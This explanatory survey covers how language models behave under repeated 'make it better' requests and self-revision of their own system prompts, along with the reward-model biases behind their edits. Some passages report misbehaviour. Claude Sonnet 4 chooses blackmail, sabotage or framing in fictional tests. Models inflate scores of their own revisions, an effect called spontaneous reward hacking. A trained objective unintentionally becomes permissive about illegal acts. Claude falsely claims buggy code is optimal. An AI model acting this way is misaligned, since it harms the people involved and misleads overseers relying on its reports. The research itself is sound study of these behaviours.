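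Strength in this sense measures how little a chain depends on its starting point. A chain that lost all trace of the original and then changed at random would also have *s* near 0 and a strength near 1. This may partly explain why "continue" had the highest strength, since a model that continues a passage doesn't need to repeat it, and the original soon disappears from the chain. An attractor for one quality also doesn't imply a fixed point for the text, because the wording can keep changing while the positivity stays at 0.5.

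None of the three tasks was a request for improvement. "Make it better" allows more freedom than rephrasing without changing the meaning and less than taking inspiration, so it would probably fall between the two.

The chains also showed that comparing two models after one round can give a different ranking than comparing them after many. In the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but by the ninth Llama's were much less toxic.

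### "Write better code"

Programs can at least be timed, whereas prose has no agreed score for quality. Woolf (2025), in *write better code*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that generates a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the largest and smallest whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and ran in 657 milliseconds. He then replied "write better code" four times in the same conversation.

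In a second run he gave a specific direction. In the system prompt he demanded "fully optimized" code, defined the term, ruled out anything unnecessary and threatened a fine of $100. In follow-up messages he told Claude that the code still did not meet that standard. The table shows how many times faster each version was than the very first program.

| Round | Open request | What Claude changed after the open request | Specific direction |
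|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | | 59 |
| 1 | 2.7 | Worked out every digit sum in advance; reorganised the program | 9.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | Split the work across processors; used a faster number library | 65 |
| 3 | 4.1 | Went back to a slower digit sum; added more structure | 100 |
| 4 | about 100 | Compiled the slow part into machine code; added "enterprise-level features" | 95 |

The open request eventually made the code faster, though not steadily. The version from round 2 crashed until Woolf repaired it by hand, and round 3 made the program slower and more bloated. Round 4 added features nobody had asked for, including logging for a monitoring service, orderly handling of a forced shutdown and a formatted results table. Woolf had only wanted a faster algorithm, and concluded that "better" was far too open-ended.

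The specific direction got a 59-fold speed-up on the first try, and its third revision matched the open run's final speed with far less code. But it also introduced a worse kind of bug. From round 1, Claude calculated the digit sum with a trick that works for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers but gives wrong answers for ordinary decimal ones. The programs from rounds 2 and 3 also didn't run as written. The 95 in the last row is the speed after Woolf pointed out the faulty digit sum and Claude fixed it.

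Woolf did only one run of each kind on one small task, so the exact speeds matter less than the pattern. The results fit the suspicion that programs broke in Javaji and colleagues' twelve-turn experiment because the prompts left out the original problem. Woolf's prompts included it, and only one of the four programs produced after the open requests failed to run.

Willison (2025), in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*, explains that the request keeps working because a model has no memory between calls. Each "write better code" is effectively a new request to suggest improvements to some code, and it makes little difference that the same model wrote that code a minute earlier. This would also explain the bloat, since a model asked to improve code can nearly always find something to add.

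### When a chain settles and when it grows

The outcome seems to depend most on whether the prompt allows "no change" as an answer. Wu and colleagues' prompt allowed it, and the abstracts eventually stopped changing. When the prompt asks for a paraphrase, which requires a change, the text ends up in a cycle or keeps varying within a narrow range. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the prompt's wording determines whether a loop converges on one region or drifts without limit.

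The outcome also depends on which quality the prompt names. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) had models repeatedly revise code for readability. The code generally changed a lot at first and then stabilized, and several variants of the same code grew more alike. Prompts that stressed comments helped the code stabilize, but prompts that stressed renaming kept it changing. A plausible reason is that a missing comment only needs to be added once, whereas a name can always be swapped for another that is about as good.

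The abstracts had little room to grow, because abstracts have a customary length and Wu and colleagues' prompt asked for conciseness. A program can always take another feature or check, and each addition gives the next round more to work on. In the twelve-turn experiment, Claude's programs grew by an average of about 41% per round in response to "refine" and "make it better". Growth at a steady percentage means that each round adds more than the last, whereas each edit to the abstracts was smaller than the one before.

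A chain of revisions can also settle by one measure but not by another. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own system prompt. The prompt's length stayed steady, but much of its vocabulary changed with every revision.

### Stable does not mean good

A model can stop making edits in response to a given prompt while the text is still wrong. In the twelve-turn experiment, Claude settled on a wrong answer to the graph problem. In Woolf's second run, Claude said after round 3 that the code had reached the theoretical minimum for the problem, but the program was still adding up digits incorrectly.

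Wang and colleagues found that their paraphrases became more predictable to a language model with each round, even when a different model had written them. This suggests that a settled text is predictable. Predictable prose is often easy to read, but it may be inaccurate, and it tends to lose whatever was unusual about the original.

In an informal experiment, *ChatGPT-4o Plays Telephone* (2025), Kai Wang had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia's article on generation loss (the way copies of copies get worse) 100 times in succession. Sentence length and complexity fell well below the original's but differed little between the 50th and 100th versions. By the end, technical terms such as "quantization" had disappeared, the article misdescribed how digital copies degrade, and its dry tone had become that of a dramatic tech blog. Wang tested only one article and picked the phrases to track by hand.

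Johnson (2025), in *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, also ran an informal test, with a request closer to an open one. He told Gemini to look for ways to improve one of his blog posts, make the changes, and repeat this ten times. He thought the second and third drafts were the best. In rounds 7 to 10, Gemini mostly swapped individual words, and the result was so stilted that he went back to his own draft. The edits became small, as in Wu and colleagues' abstracts, but Johnson thought they were making his post worse.

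More systematic studies also find that errors build up over repeated processing. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly passed texts through chains of translations, found that some distortion was unavoidable, although low temperatures and restrictive prompts reduced it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models edit documents over many steps and found that the type of damage depended on the model. Deletions made up 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rest was mostly altered content, which is probably harder to catch because a changed figure doesn't leave a gap the way a missing paragraph does.

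Wu and colleagues suggest ending a chain once the edits have stayed small for a couple of rounds. That would save effort on a text like an abstract, but it doesn't show which version to keep. Johnson would have done best to stop after two or three rounds, while the edits were still substantial. Someone who stopped Woolf's open chain after round 3, when the program had just become slower, would have missed a version that ran about 25 times faster.

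## What models choose when they must define "better" themselves

Most of the repeated-revision experiments had some standard for improvement. Wu and colleagues asked for clarity and conciseness, and Woolf's programs could at least be judged by their running time. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov of Rancho BioSciences deliberately left the standard to the models. He had six models write and rewrite their own system prompts, deciding for themselves what counted as better. Some stopped after a version or two, while others kept going until they hit a limit.

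### The instruction and the loop

Each run started from an empty system prompt. The model was instructed to create a better version of itself and told, "What 'better' means is entirely up to you to decide." It was also asked which values it wanted to preserve or enhance, and told that stopping was acceptable.

Stroganov used two more instructions for comparison. One assigned no goal and let the model do anything it liked with the tools, including nothing. The other asked the model to make itself happier. Each of the six models did three runs under each of the three instructions, for a total of 54.

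Every run repeated the same steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a handover note from the version that wrote it.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It opens conversations with a copy of itself that follows the draft, and plays the part of the user.
4. It writes an evaluation of the answers.
5. It commits the draft as the next level, abandons it and tries another, or declares that no further change is worthwhile, which ends the run.

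The empty prompt was level 0 and the first committed prompt was level 1. Runs had a cap of 20 levels, with one exception. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to level 101 to see whether it would stop, and it still hadn't by then.

A system prompt is harder to judge than an email, because its quality shows only in the answers a model gives while following it. The result therefore depends heavily on the test conversations in step 3, which the models made up themselves. When the instruction was to become better, 50% to 87% of a model's test conversations were routine requests for explanations or help.

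### Which models stopped

The table shows the three runs in which each model had to define "better". The last two columns cover all nine of each model's runs.

| Model | Runs that stopped | Last level of each run | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 68% | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 11, 20, 20 | 16% | 2.7 |
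| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 20, 20, 101 | 4% | 2.8 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 18, 18, 19 | 18% | 5.0 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 0 of 3 | 20, 20, 20 | 44% | 5.3 |

Grok-4's runs ended because they exceeded the amount of text xAI's service would accept, so some might have stopped later without that limit. One of its happiness runs did not stop until level 20.

Luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the Claude models and the rest. If the seven runs that stopped were drawn at random from the 18, they would include all six Claude runs about once in 2,650 draws. The rate for any one model is much less certain. A model that stops in only 37% of runs would still stop in all three runs about 5% of the time.

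Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This holds across all 54 runs, but mainly because the Claude models always stopped. The four other models stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier and 1 of 12 when told to become better. For them, the instruction mattered at least as much as the model. All three instructions allowed stopping, so permission to leave a text alone isn't always enough to make a model stop. A request for something "better" may imply that the model should write another version.

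The Claude models tested more and rejected far more of their own drafts. In several runs Opus wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" Careful testing alone doesn't seem to lead a model to stop, though. Gemini compared old and new prompts on the same question more often than Sonnet did and never stopped under this instruction. Grok reused old test questions 37 times, far more than any other model, and didn't stop either.

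The rejection rates also depend partly on when a model stops. A model that tries five drafts, rejects them all and ends the run at level 2 will have a high rejection rate. Five rejections after 18 committed levels would hardly affect the average.

The "empty" system prompt may not have been empty either. AI companies can add instructions and safety filters that outsiders can't see, and these might make a model more or less likely to use a tool that ends the task. The experiment can't separate their effects from the model's own tendencies. All six models now have successors, which may behave differently.

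### Ways of carrying on

Models that didn't stop differed in the kinds of edits they made. Stroganov measured these edits partly by the overlap in vocabulary between consecutive prompts, which is the number of distinct words in both prompts divided by the number in at least one. If two prompts have 100 distinct words each and share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or about 0.54.

GPT-4o's overlap was typically close to that figure. Its prompts stayed around 200 to 300 words in the long run, but about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. At level 50, it kept all eight sections of the previous prompt and changed labels, for example from "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and from "Innovative" to "Pioneering". The note explaining the change described a "remarkable evolution".

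Grok-4 mostly added virtues to a stable text, and its overlap soon rose above 0.9. Virtues are easy to add because there is seldom an argument against any particular one. One run began with a single 78-word sentence and ended with a 212-word list that included new items such as sustainability, privacy and mental health. In another, Grok's only change at level 18 was to add "health literacy" to a bullet point, which it called "a genuine step forward".

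Gemini-3 Pro replaced its persona entirely. In one run, the persona was a Strategic Thought Partner at level 5, a High-Fidelity Cognitive Co-Processor at level 10, an Agile Strategist at level 15 and an Insight Engine at level 20. The model's median overlap under this instruction was 0.28, so two prompts of equal size would share fewer than half their words.

GPT-5.1 kept most of its wording and added to it. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words at level 1 to 2,400 by level 20.

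Willison's explanation of why "write better code" keeps working probably applies here too. At each level, the model gets a new request for a better version, with only a prompt and a note from the previous level. But the Claude models got the same kind of request and ended the run, so the lack of memory can't be the whole reason.

Repeated revision sometimes made prompts shorter. When asked to become happier, Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words at level 1 to eight at level 6: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 expanded its prompt to 2,813 words in one run, largely by listing feelings it was allowed to have.

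### Did the new prompts change the answers?

A note claiming an improvement is weak evidence that one occurred, so Stroganov also ran a blind audit of the "better" runs. For each of a sample of committed changes, Stroganov took a question the model had used to test the new prompt and generated two fresh answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, following the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An answer won if the model picked it both times, and if the choice changed with the order, Stroganov recorded the pair as indistinguishable.

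| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Gemini is missing because Google no longer offered the model by the time of the audit.)

GPT-4o's result is striking because the 20 changes ran from its first commit to level 96. But "indistinguishable" here means only that the differences were too small to overcome the judge's position bias. A judge picking at random would choose the same answer in both orders about half the time, so it would reverse all 20 choices only about once in a million tries. GPT-4o must therefore have consistently favoured the first answer or the second. A judge without that bias might have found some differences. The audit's second judge was also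 GPT-4o, with no system prompt, so it doesn't settle the question.

GPT-5.1's changes seem to have made its answers worse, with eight losses and three wins. The judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers that GPT-5.1 gave under its older prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because 11 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The audit also limited answers to 800 tokens, or about 600 words. If the newer prompts led to longer answers, the limit may have cut some of them off and caused them to lose.

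The Claude models' good results come mostly from the first commit, where the old prompt was empty and the new one was compared with the model's ordinary behaviour. Opus won five of six of these comparisons, and Sonnet won four of six. The two models made only three later changes in total, and the six comparisons of those changes produced two wins, two losses and two indistinguishable results. With so few later changes and no further versions to test, the audit can't show that the Claude models stopped at the right time.

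Across all five models, a model's first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes, evaluations and stopping declarations and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to check.

Each model judged its own work, so Opus's seven wins mean that Opus preferred its later versions. Human judges or a different model could have disagreed.

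### The values all six models wrote down

The models stopped at different points, but many of the same values appeared in their prompts. Stroganov took the first and last committed prompts from all 54 runs, for a total of 102, because the first prompt was also the last in the six runs that ended at level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each prompt into single statements, marked those that presented something as good, and named their themes. Keyword rules then sorted the themes into 21 groups. A value counted as shared if it appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs.

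Clarity, curiosity and honesty met the cut-off. Helpfulness fell one run short, because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. A cut-off of four would add helpfulness to the list, while a cut-off of six would leave the list empty, because each of the three shared values appeared in exactly five runs for at least one model. Words such as "accurate" and "transparent" were counted as signs of honesty, since GPT-4o rarely wrote "honest".

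These counts pool all three instructions, so they don't isolate what the models consider better. The instruction about "better" also asked for values, so a list of values is an unsurprising reply.

Other values varied more. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.1 each embraced admitting uncertainty in at least six of nine runs, while the other three models did so in one run each. Safety counted as an embraced value for Grok-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The Claude models tended to write safety as a rule, which the method doesn't count as embracing it.

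The paper describes the shared values as stable, but their wording was less stable. In a separate keyword count for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of the four from one level to the next. Sonnet's eight-word prompt, for example, has no word for helpfulness.

The models probably had these values before the loop began. Stroganov asked five of them, with no system prompt, to describe themselves, their values and their principles, then compared the answers with the prompts from the end of each run. Every model's prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the margins ranged from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. They were small partly because the comparison used only 14 groups of keywords, and a model's ordinary self-description usually contained 11 to 13 of them.

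All this evidence is about what models write in a prompt, and it leaves open whether those words reveal an objective. Stroganov didn't test whether a prompt that praises honesty leads to more honest answers, and GPT-4o kept the shared value words through 100 revisions even though its own judge couldn't reliably detect any difference between the results. Stroganov is the only author. Claude models did much of the labelling and helped write the paper, which discloses their help as a possible source of bias. The logs are public, so other researchers can repeat the labelling with people or another model.

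*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) has the outside measure that Stroganov's experiment lacks. An agent repeatedly improved a program while following values that the researchers had given it, and its results on the task showed how well each set of values worked. When the agent could revise its values, the best-performing sets got worse and the worst-performing sets got better. The revisions may have pulled every set towards the model's defaults. But aimless revision could also narrow the gap, because it is more likely to worsen the best sets and improve the worst.

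### A broad principle used in training

Well before Stroganov's experiments, models were interpreting a broad standard during training. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a chatbot could learn good behaviour from little more than the principle "do what's best for humanity".

The team, mostly at Anthropic, used Constitutional AI, a form of preference training. One model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle, and the grading model learns from those picks instead of people's.

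Kundu and colleagues trained one grader on specific principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They trained another on the same questions and answers, but with nine general principles about the good of humanity. One of the nine was to choose the answer that would please "someone who deeply loves humanity". Only the principles differed, so the comparison shows what was lost by using a broad standard.

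The loss was fairly small for most traits. On about 1,000 test questions for each of nine related traits, the general grader sometimes came close to the specific one. It did worst on insisting on having an identity, preferring the intended answer nearly 60% of the time, not far above chance. The paper suggests that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. The broad principles worked only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Graders with 52 billion or fewer missed most of the traits.

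A third grading model, trained on the general principles and a wider set of questions, recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs of answers on which four crowdworkers had agreed.

The researchers then used that third grader to train chatbots. When they combined it with human judgments of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the chatbot as helpful as one trained with Anthropic's earlier, more specific constitution, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness judgments, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps. Evasiveness is a reasonable response to the principles as written, since four of the nine are about which answer carries less risk, threat or harm, and a refusal does well on all of those.

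The experiment was less open than the short principle suggests. Three more of the nine principles contrast humanity's good with the AI's own goals or interests. The 97,706 training questions came from a list of problem traits, which the researchers had started with the same five traits. The training therefore pointed towards the behaviour the tests checked, and the model had less to work out for itself than one told only to become "better".

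Most of the tests also measured what the chatbots said. Kundu and colleagues say that a low stated desire for power doesn't establish that a system is safe. On multiple-choice questions about beliefs and desires, the new chatbots answered "No" to almost everything, apparently because they had learned not to express preferences at all.

They worry most that the method leaves an AI system to interpret "good for humanity". They expect the interpretation to be "culture-bound" and to depend in complicated ways on the model's training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of such methods, adds that developers may struggle to detect a resulting bias before they release the system. Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, and they recommend using both general and specific principles.

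### Later work on broad principles

Anthropic has moved towards broad principles, but it explains them at length. Its announcement of Claude's new constitution says that its old list of standalone principles was the wrong approach, and that models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it in new situations. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model more predictable.

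In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training examples work better when they include reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant didn't do these things lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

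A much smaller set of examples, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well, but only when Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. This supports using detailed, well-explained principles but doesn't support using vague ones.

Written explanations can also resolve ambiguity in training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

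The effect has limits. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used a charter of seven rules, but the later training examples covered only five. Earlier training on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Sometimes a model's own idea of good rules is mediocre. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), simulated agents gathered and deposited resources in a shared world. Agents told to be helpful, honest and harmless scored 0.249, those given a rulebook that a language model wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and those given a rulebook found by evolutionary search scored 0.556. Under the model's rulebook, 54.7% of the agents' actions were social, such as sending messages, whereas the search found that agents did better when they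 communicated less. But the search produced rules such as "Deposit immediately", which suit that simulation and would not help an assistant that has to answer whatever people ask.

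## Where the supplied direction comes from

Models from different companies tend to revise texts in the same direction, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with student essays. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a similar result for 300 personal stories. Given a generic request to improve the stories, all three models shifted 13 markers of style the same way, and the revised stories had fewer contractions and less first person. This suggests a shared cause, and there are at least four candidates.

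### Four explanations

One possible source is preference training. If raters slightly favour fuller, tidier or more confident answers, training can amplify that preference into a consistent tendency across everything the model writes, including its edits. Companies ask their raters much the same question, so their models would develop similar tendencies.

Another source is imitation. Models learn from far more edited, published writing than rough drafts, and their training data also includes before-and-after examples from style guides. A request to improve a text signals that the "after" version comes next, so the model writes what usually appears there, and it may do this without any preference for that kind of prose.

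The supplied direction may also be a prediction of what the requester wants. Most people who paste in a complaint and type "improve this" probably want it to sound more professional. When the prompt includes nothing else about the sender, following the most common preference is a sensible default because it will satisfy the most people.

Finally, the direction may come from the model's own judgement of quality. A model that can pick the better of two texts might use the same ability while writing, so that "make it better" works like an instruction to raise the score the model would give the text.

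| Explanation | What to compare | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | The same model before and after that stage | The direction appears or strengthens, and matches what raters favour |
| Imitation | A model trained only to predict text | It already revises in that direction |
| Guessing what the requester wants | The same text and request, with different stated aims | The direction changes with the aim |
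| Self-judgement | Scores from the model that made the edits and from other judges | The model overrates its own edits, and stops when it sees no gain |

All four explanations could be partly right, and they conflict only if one is taken to account for nearly everything. Preference training starts from a model that already imitates, and raters may reward good guesses about what people want. The same training also shapes how the model judges other texts.

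### From comparisons to habits

Raters also get a fairly open request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that they interpret words such as "helpful" differently, and that when two answers have different strengths, they judge by whichever quality stands out. Length and formatting are noticeable before a rater starts reading.

The grading model, usually called a reward model, gives each answer *R* to a request *Q* a score *W*(*Q*, *R*). In the standard formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the probability that a rater prefers *R*₁ to *R*₂ is

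*P*(*R*₁ ≻ *R*₂ | *Q*) = *σ*(*W*(*Q*, *R*₁) − *W*(*Q*, *R*₂)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. When they train the chatbot on its scores, they subtract a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. A number *β* sets the size of the penalty. (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.)

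A mild preference can become a strong habit at this point. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If the list were the only reason for their choice, it would be worth ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points. A chatbot that maximised its score perfectly would then multiply its original odds of writing a list by e^(0.64/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 600, so a model that used lists in 10% of its answers would end up using them in over 98%. With *β* = 1, it would use them in only 17%. Real preference training doesn't reach this optimum, but according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), it greatly amplifies raters' slight preference for longer answers.

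### What raters and reward models favour

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. It compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written each one. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower.

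Participants may have preferred longer answers partly because they contained more useful information. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. But the median answer was only 57 words, so people who are used to long answers might feel differently.

Tone also matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a slight preference for positive, supportive answers and a consistent but modest length bias.

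Reward models can exaggerate these leanings before the chatbot learns from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest about the same. They made 100 pairs each for extra length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and compared the choices of four open reward models and three model judges with those of people. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

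The reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half the pairs, and least about lists, in about 15%. The model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Raters in the training data picked an answer with jargon over one without it only 54.4% of the time, so a slight preference in the data may have become a much stronger one in the reward models. All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons, though, so others may have different biases.

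A bias toward jargon and positive words matches how models revise essays. A bias toward longer text matches less well, since Llama 3.1 70B shortened student essays but lengthened very short arguments, as if adjusting both toward a customary length. Developers' attempts to correct the length bias could explain some of the shortening. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but some that had been trained not to favor wordy answers scored short wrong answers above longer correct ones.

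Most of this evidence is about answers to questions, and raters who like a long explanation of exercise might not want a longer version of their own email.

### Finding objectives in a training run

Tests like these can find only the biases that someone thought to test for. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a method called Obj-Disco that looks for objectives in the training run itself. It needs the reward for each answer and copies of the model saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints. It then repeats four steps:

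1. Predict the rewards from the objectives found so far, and pick out the prompts where the predictions are furthest off.
2. Show another language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to describe the main trend in words.
3. Score the answers on each proposed objective, and select the one that improves the predictions most.
4. Keep it only if a panel of model judges can score answers similarly from the description alone, and if the scores follow a simple curve over training.

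The researchers tried this on a dialogue model trained with an open reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In a representative run, the objectives were specific and clear practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), greater length (0.27) and, though nobody had intended it, more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). The method found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, so a single run can easily miss one. A simpler method, which prompted a model to propose all the objectives at once, never found any.

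With other reward models, the objectives depended on the task and included conciseness for summaries and logic for code. That may help explain why a model lengthens one text and shortens another.

To test the lists, the researchers trained new models on the discovered objectives alone. In every setting, these models earned over 90% of the reward that the original training had produced. But the measure doesn't subtract what a model earns before training. If a model already earned 80% of the final reward before training, a result of 90% would mean the list had recovered only half of the gain.

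People also picked which of four models' answers was most similar to an answer from the original trained model. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best rival method and 20.6% for the untrained model. Chance would be 25%, so the lists capture some of what training did but leave a lot out.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin didn't examine open requests for improvement separately. A developer could do so by running the method on editing prompts and checking whether the objectives match the direction of the edits. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial chatbots, because companies keep the checkpoints and rewards private.

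### What professional writers take out

Professional writers dislike much of what models tend to put in. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 of them to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, nearly eight per paragraph, and sorted the faults into seven categories. Common faults included clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose and poor sentence structure. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

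In one paragraph, a father and daughter enter a restaurant "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks", an atmospheric detail supplied by the model. The writer replaced it with a reason for the scene, explaining that the two had eaten there together for two years, since the mother's death.

Models could make some of these improvements when the prompt included examples of the professional writers' edits. Expert readers preferred the models' edits to the untouched paragraphs, and the writers' edits to both. So the florid style isn't the best the models can do.

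In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers used an enlarged set of 1,282 before-and-after pairs to train reward models for writing quality. They tested these models on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The best one scored 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3, 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

The 74.3% is an average over the five collections, and one of them mostly tests whether a judge can spot model-written text. An AI detector scored 100% on it. Without that collection, the best model averages about 68% and o3 about 63%, a much smaller lead.

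The more practical test used new drafts. A model edited each draft 20 times, and the trained reward model picked the best version. Nine professional writers then ranked that version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The reward model agreed with the writers 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point.

It did no better than chance (51.0%) at predicting votes by ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site. Those votes may just be noisy, as the researchers suggest, or they may reflect different tastes. If tastes do differ, a chatbot trained on ordinary users' votes could learn to write in ways that professional writers would edit out. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute some of the florid description to raters' preference for wordy answers.

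### Do models revise towards their own taste?

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues tested whether a model would start tailoring its writing to its own scoring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each acted as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay and gave advice, and the author revised it. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays with the same rubric.

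The scores GPT-3.5 gave as judge rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

The shared conversation seems to have caused the inflation in the judge's scores. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge could see different numbers of earlier drafts. With the conversation in view, a judge may treat the changes as improvements because it suggested them and can see that the author made them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge shared the same blind spots, which would fit a model writing to its own taste. But if the essays had come to suit GPT-3.5's taste, it should have overrated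 them without the conversation too.

Later studies give a mixed picture of self-refinement:

- In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents that reviewed their own work improved their research ideas and experiments, typically by two or three points. Revising the papers themselves tended to leave scores unchanged or lower them.
- *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) found that average scores rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds of grading by models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own first submissions an average of 0%, as two stronger models did.
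- People who rated ten rounds of edits in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) liked documents less when a model had inserted too much text, even if the insertions were correct.

A model's bias towards its own work depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) concludes that the bias is clearest when a model judges free-form prose, and weak or missing when a program can check the revision. It could therefore matter most in open requests to improve an essay. In the benchmark collection that pairs model writing with human writing, GPT-4o chose the human text only 7.5% of the time, although the benchmark counts that text as better.

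Earlier work described in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that this apparent loyalty is a preference for text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is evidence against self-judgement as the main cause. However, a model could have had that preference since pre-training, in which case self-judgement would be hard to distinguish from imitation.

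Self-judgement also doesn't explain why GPT-4o kept rewriting its system prompt in Stroganov's experiment when its own blind comparisons found no reliable difference.

### Before and after training

Comparing a base model, which has had only pre-training, with its finished version shows what post-training adds. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how both kinds of model continued the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles and other texts, at similar lengths. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the finished models' continuations as AI-written, compared with 9.2% of the base models'. The finished models' continuations also shared fewer and shorter passages with a large archive of human writing.

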